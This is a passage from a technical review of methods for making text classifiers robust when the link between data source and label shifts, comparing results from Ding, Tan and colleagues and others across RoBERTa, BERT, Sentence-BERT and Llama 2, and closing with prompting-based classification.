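| | Group DRO | 0.132 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
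| | Adversarial training | 0.247 | 0.72 | 0.37 | −0.35 |
| | DAPPER, best λ | 0.088 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | None | 0.119 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| | DAPPER, best λ | 0.121 | 0.88 | 0.71 | −0.17 |

The untreated RoBERTa is Ding's weaker baseline. His stronger baseline had a worst-case AUPRC of 0.67, so the RoBERTa methods improved on it by less than the table suggests.

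Ding gives a margin for each AUPRC, usually between 0.01 and 0.05. Averages over six settings should vary less, so a difference of 0.05 between two of them is probably not due to chance. The differences between backdoor adjustment and DistMatch on Sentence-BERT embeddings (0.01) and between MMD and DistMatch with mixup on RoBERTa (0.02) are too small to show which method is better. All the averages come from the same three tasks, and adding a fourth could change the order.

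A simple classifier, logistic regression on Sentence-BERT embeddings, has better average worst-case performance than any of the RoBERTa methods when used with either backdoor adjustment or DistMatch. RoBERTa does better on drug abuse, where its worst-case scores with MMD were 0.95 and 0.96, compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for backdoor adjustment on the embeddings.

Most of the methods improve performance in the worst case but reduce it in the best case. Backdoor adjustment on embeddings raises the average of the two cases only from 0.80 to 0.81. If the only possibilities were no shift and a complete reversal, backdoor adjustment would improve expected performance on either kind of feature when the chance of a reversal was above about 43%. For DAPPER on Llama 2, the chance would have to be above 60%. DistMatch with mixup improved RoBERTa in both cases, but only compared with the weak baseline.

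### A fairer measure than the slope

By its slope, backdoor adjustment on embeddings looks mediocre, at 0.080 compared with 0.108 for no adjustment. The cause is mainly one task, cognitive distortions, where its slopes are −0.149 and −0.173. The AUPRCs for that task give a different impression:

| Cognitive distortions, Sentence-BERT | Test alpha 0.2 | Test alpha 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment, trained at 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
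| No adjustment, trained at 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Backdoor adjustment, trained at 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Backdoor adjustment, trained at 5 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Without adjustment, each model does better on the test mix that resembles its own training data. With adjustment, the two models score almost the same on each test mix, even though source and label were linked in opposite ways in their training data. Both score lower at a test alpha of 5, probably because positives from the second source are harder to recognise. This drop shows up in the slope as a lack of robustness, although the classifier now barely depends on the training link.

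Averaging over both training directions removes the problem, because each test mix is then the best case for one model and the worst case for the other. The last column of the first table therefore better shows how much a method still relies on the source, as long as the test sets for the two directions were otherwise alike. Ding does not make this comparison. In that column, backdoor adjustment has a difference close to zero for both kinds of features, while MMD and DistMatch with mixup leave RoBERTa with a difference of about 0.1.

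### Eighteen methods on BERT

Tan and colleagues used Ding's drug abuse and hate speech data and added a third pooled task, predicting from notes written in the first 48 hours of a hospital stay whether the patient died in hospital. In that task, one source is patients admitted through the emergency room, and the other is patients admitted by referral or normal delivery. In training, 80% of the documents from one source were positive, compared with 20% from the other. The main test swapped these rates, so a classifier that used only the source would fall from 80% accuracy to 20%.

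For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then ran the best one five times. They repeated the experiment on three tasks where Z was the patient's sex, whether a comment mentions Black people, or whether a sentence pair comes from fiction, rather than a data source. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the swap for ten of the methods.

| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Three other tasks, average |
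|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Subsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Oversampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| MMD | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Within-label adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
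| Dual Filter | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.06 between runs. On the drug abuse task, rebalancing gained 0.04 and several other methods did equally well, so the methods hardly differ there. The gains from subsampling were larger on the other tasks. On the sentence pairs, it raised the score from 0.36 to 0.63 despite discarding 60% of the training documents.

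The four methods with the highest average scores all balance the data in some way. LISA blends pairs of training examples that share either a source or a label, but not both. Tan and colleagues cite work from 2024 suggesting that LISA's gains may come from the balance this pairing creates rather than from the blending. Their own results fit that explanation, because mixup, which blends random pairs, scored on average only 0.01 above ordinary training, both on the pooled tasks and on the other three.

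When predicting death in hospital, even the best method scored below 0.50 on the worst group, which is worse than random guessing. Notes from the first two days may contain little information about whether a patient will survive, leaving the classifier with little to use instead of the source.

### Where the gain comes from

Tan and colleagues also calculated AUPRC in two ways, once on all the documents together and once for each source separately, averaging the results. After the swap, the two measures tell different stories:

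| Training | Pooled tasks, all documents together | Pooled tasks, each source separately | Other tasks, all documents together | Other tasks, each group separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Oversampling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Subsampling | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Rebalancing greatly improves the combined ranking but barely changes the ranking within each source. The ordinary model had mostly been ranking one source's documents too high relative to the other's, and rebalancing corrected that. A hospital network that reviews each site's highest-ranked notes separately might therefore gain little from any of these methods.

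The same result suggests that BERT learned useful content from the confounded data. If so, a correction that raises or lowers the scores of all notes from a source together, as label-rate correction does when the source is known, could give much of the improvement without retraining. Tan and colleagues did not test this.

### Where the two comparisons disagree

MMD and mixup helped much more in Ding's experiments than in the BERT benchmark. Ding's mixup raised RoBERTa's worst-case AUPRC from 0.57 to 0.73 without any balancing. In the benchmark, mixup raised AUPRC after the swap only from 0.69 to 0.71, and MMD raised it to 0.70. Ding's weaker baseline could explain much of the difference. For the benchmark, Tan and colleagues stopped training when the validation score stopped improving, so their ordinary model had less chance to memorise its training documents, and mixup had less memorisation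 to prevent.

Both studies found little benefit from group DRO. The formula in Tan and colleagues' paper minimises the loss on the worst source, not the worst combination of source and label, so the choice of groups may explain the poor results better than the method itself does.

The benchmark also does not support the theoretical preference for within-label invariance. Tan and colleagues derive that condition as their training goal, but the adversarial method that applies it did no better than the one that matches the sources overall (0.56 and 0.57 on the pooled tasks).

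They left backdoor adjustment out of the main comparison because it was not designed for networks that training changes from end to end. They do give some results for a version that supplies the source to BERT as an extra embedding:

| Task | Ordinary training | Backdoor adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Hate speech | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Toxic comments | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Death in hospital, by sex | 0.28 | 0.39 |
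| Sentence pairs | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because backdoor adjustment used default settings while ordinary training used tuned ones. Tuning seems unlikely to explain all of the drop on drug abuse, since BERT without balanced batches scored 0.85 there with default settings. Ding's good results for backdoor adjustment all come from logistic regression on fixed features, so they may not carry over to fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues nevertheless suggest backdoor adjustment and DAPPER to developers whose models prove sensitive to the shift, although their benchmark does not include DAPPER.

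### Broader benchmarks

Research on other kinds of shift has had similarly disappointing results. Tan and colleagues built their software on DomainBed, a 2020 toolkit in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for making image classifiers work on new kinds of data. Tan and colleagues report that ordinary training with balanced groups did better on average in DomainBed than the leading specialised methods of the time, which produced very small gains.

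For text, the most common test is CivilComments, the toxic comment task from *WILDS*. Its training and test comments come from different articles, but the test does not deliberately reverse the link between identity and toxicity. In one set of results from Yang and colleagues, specialised methods did little for the worst group:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
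|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4% | 63.2% | 89.8% | 7.8% |
| Mixup | 84.6% | 65.8% | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.2% | 61.5% | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.0% | 51.0% | 86.5% | 14.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 69.1% | 42.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% |

The last two methods do not need recorded groups. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified, and Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one to find examples that contradict the bias. Both did much worse than ordinary training, though on the pooled tasks in the BERT benchmark they scored 0.58 and 0.57, about the same as ordinary training. They do not look like a good substitute for source records.

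Group DRO ranked the comments as well as ordinary training did, but its probabilities were about twice as far from the truth, which is a drawback for anyone who plans to correct the predictions with EM.

### How validation data change the ranking

Most methods have a setting that controls their strength, and developers choose it by comparing scores on labelled validation documents. The mix of sources in those documents can determine which method appears best.

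DAPPER on Llama 2 has the highest worst-case AUPRC in Ding's comparison when λ is chosen on the reversed mix. If the validation data had the same link as the training data, the untreated model would score higher, 0.91 to 0.71.

The validation data in the BERT benchmark had the same link between source and label as the training data. Tuning on it may have put invariant training at a disadvantage, because a strong penalty removes a cue that still improves predictions on such data. The chosen MMD settings offer some support for this. Tan and colleagues searched strengths between 0.1 and 10, and the best value was about 0.1 on five of the six tasks and 0.4 on the other. The adversarial methods did not show this pattern. Subsampling and oversampling have no strength to tune, so this problem does not affect them.

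Worst-group accuracy should avoid the difficulty if each group combines a source and a label, but the benchmark may have used whole sources as groups. Small groups would also make the measure unreliable. The drug abuse experiment had 2,162 notes and set aside a fifth for validation, so each of the two rarer combinations would have about 43 validation notes. One error would then change a combination's accuracy by more than two percentage points, and the choice of the best of 16 settings would depend partly on chance.

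Better validation data would not have fixed ordinary training's poor accuracy on the reversed mix. Tan and colleagues saved the model ten times during training and tested each version on both mixes. Accuracy on the original mix was high from the start, while accuracy on the reversed mix rose slowly or fell. Even the version that did best on the reversed mix scored well below the model's accuracy on the original one. Among the five runs, those that scored higher on the original mix did not reliably score higher on the reversed mix, so choosing the run with the best original-mix score does not protect against the change.

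Landeiro and Culotta's approach of choosing settings on many simulated shifts would suit most of these methods, but neither comparison used it.

### Llama 2 embeddings in 2023

In 2023, Ding and colleagues tested whether a model trained on far more text would depend less on the habits of two hospitals. They used embeddings from the three sizes of Llama 2, an openly available language model. They ran each document through the network, averaged the final-layer numbers over all the document's words and word fragments, and fitted a logistic regression to the result, leaving the network itself unchanged.

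The table shows the average absolute slope over three overall positive rates, for a training alpha of 0.33.

| Features | Drug abuse, plain | Drug abuse, adjusted | Hate speech, plain | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word presence | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
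| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.018 |

On drug abuse, the smallest Llama 2 had about half the slope of Sentence-BERT. For instance, the slopes were 0.013 for Llama 2 and 0.028 for Sentence-BERT when the overall positive rate was 72%, and 0.024 and 0.044 when it was 48%. But plain word vectors, which contain no knowledge from pretraining, had slopes close to Llama 2's in the same two settings, at 0.016 and 0.024. On hate speech, all the unadjusted features were about equally sensitive. A tenfold increase in the size of Llama 2 made no consistent difference.

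Ding and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In discussing the drug abuse results, they say that foundation models (large pretrained models such as Llama 2 and Sentence-BERT) have "no innate advantage" in robustness over word vectors, but in their conclusion they say that the embeddings show "some out-of-the-box robustness". The first statement fits the figures better. The unadjusted Llama 2 slopes are usually smaller than those for words, but by 0.006 at most, and the study gives no margins of error for them. Sentence-BERT was more sensitive than words on the drug abuse data.

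Both kinds of embeddings did improve performance, with a higher AUPRC than word vectors, most clearly on hate speech. Backdoor adjustment then made most of them less sensitive to changes in the mix of sources.

The comparison between model sizes has some weaknesses. The embeddings have 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions, which is a lot for training sets of 800 clinical notes, and the researchers had to store the largest model's weights at lower precision to fit it into memory.

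### Fine-tuning a larger model

Ding's later results for a fully trained classifier show more clearly when size helps. The next table gives how much AUPRC untreated classifiers lose when the link reverses. Each figure is the best case minus the worst, averaged over the two training directions.

| Classifier | Cognitive distortions | Hate speech | Drug abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
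| Logistic regression on Sentence-BERT | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Fine-tuned Llama 2 lost the least performance on drug abuse and the most on cognitive distortions. It detects drug abuse almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of at least 0.95 even after the reversal, so information about the source adds little. Cognitive distortions are harder to identify from a short message, while typed messages are easy to tell from transcribed speech, and a larger model can use that difference as readily as a smaller one.

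On this evidence, whether a larger model still needs adjustment depends on how well it can do the task without using the source. A 2026 model would probably do better than Llama 2 on cognitive distortions and so gain less from using the source, but this is a prediction. Fine-tuning would still reward the model for using anything the source revealed about the label.

Two newer studies, both described by Tan and colleagues, suggest that the training mix still matters for pretrained models. Cohen-Wang and co-workers (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset gave much more robust models than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one. Korakakis and co-workers (2025) blended examples from different sources and improved results on smaller groups in all three main designs of language model, including the decoder-only design of Llama and most chatbots. Neither study, as Tan and colleagues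 describe it, swapped the label rates of pooled sources.

### Prompting instead of training

Many developers now classify text by giving a language model a written instruction. If the instruction only defines drug abuse and asks whether a note describes it, there is no training set from which the model could learn the two hospitals' label rates or associate B's header with drug abuse. A change in those rates therefore does not make anything the model has learned about the hospitals out of date.

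Such a model can still treat the sources differently. It may have learned in pretraining to associate a style of writing with drug abuse, or it may misinterpret one hospital's abbreviations more often. Its performance could then vary with the test alpha. A developer could check for this by comparing the model's scores for negative notes from A and B, then doing the same for positive notes.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt can bring back the original problem. Suppose a developer draws 20 examples at random from the two-hospital training data. On average, 7.5 of them are positive notes from B and only 0.5 are positive notes from A. About 60% of such prompts would contain no positive note from A, so every positive example in them would carry B's header. Using five examples from each combination of hospital and label would remove that link between hospital and label. Telling the model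 that half of B's notes are positive would restore the link, and the statement would become false if B's rate changed.

None of the studies described above tests how strongly current models rely on such a link. Tan and colleagues published their benchmark in May 2026, but every model in it is a fine-tuned BERT. Iqbal and colleagues tested a model from September 2026 but did not pool sources. The case for adjustment under confounding shift in current models therefore rests on results from older models and on reasoning about how the examples reach the model.

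The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write two prompts for the same model, one with examples at an alpha of 0.2 and one with examples at an alpha of 5, and test both on the same notes. If the model doesn't rely on the link, the two prompts should perform about equally well on every test mix, as Ding's adjusted classifiers nearly did. New notes would be preferable, because CivilComments and the sentence pairs are public and a current model may have been trained on their labels.
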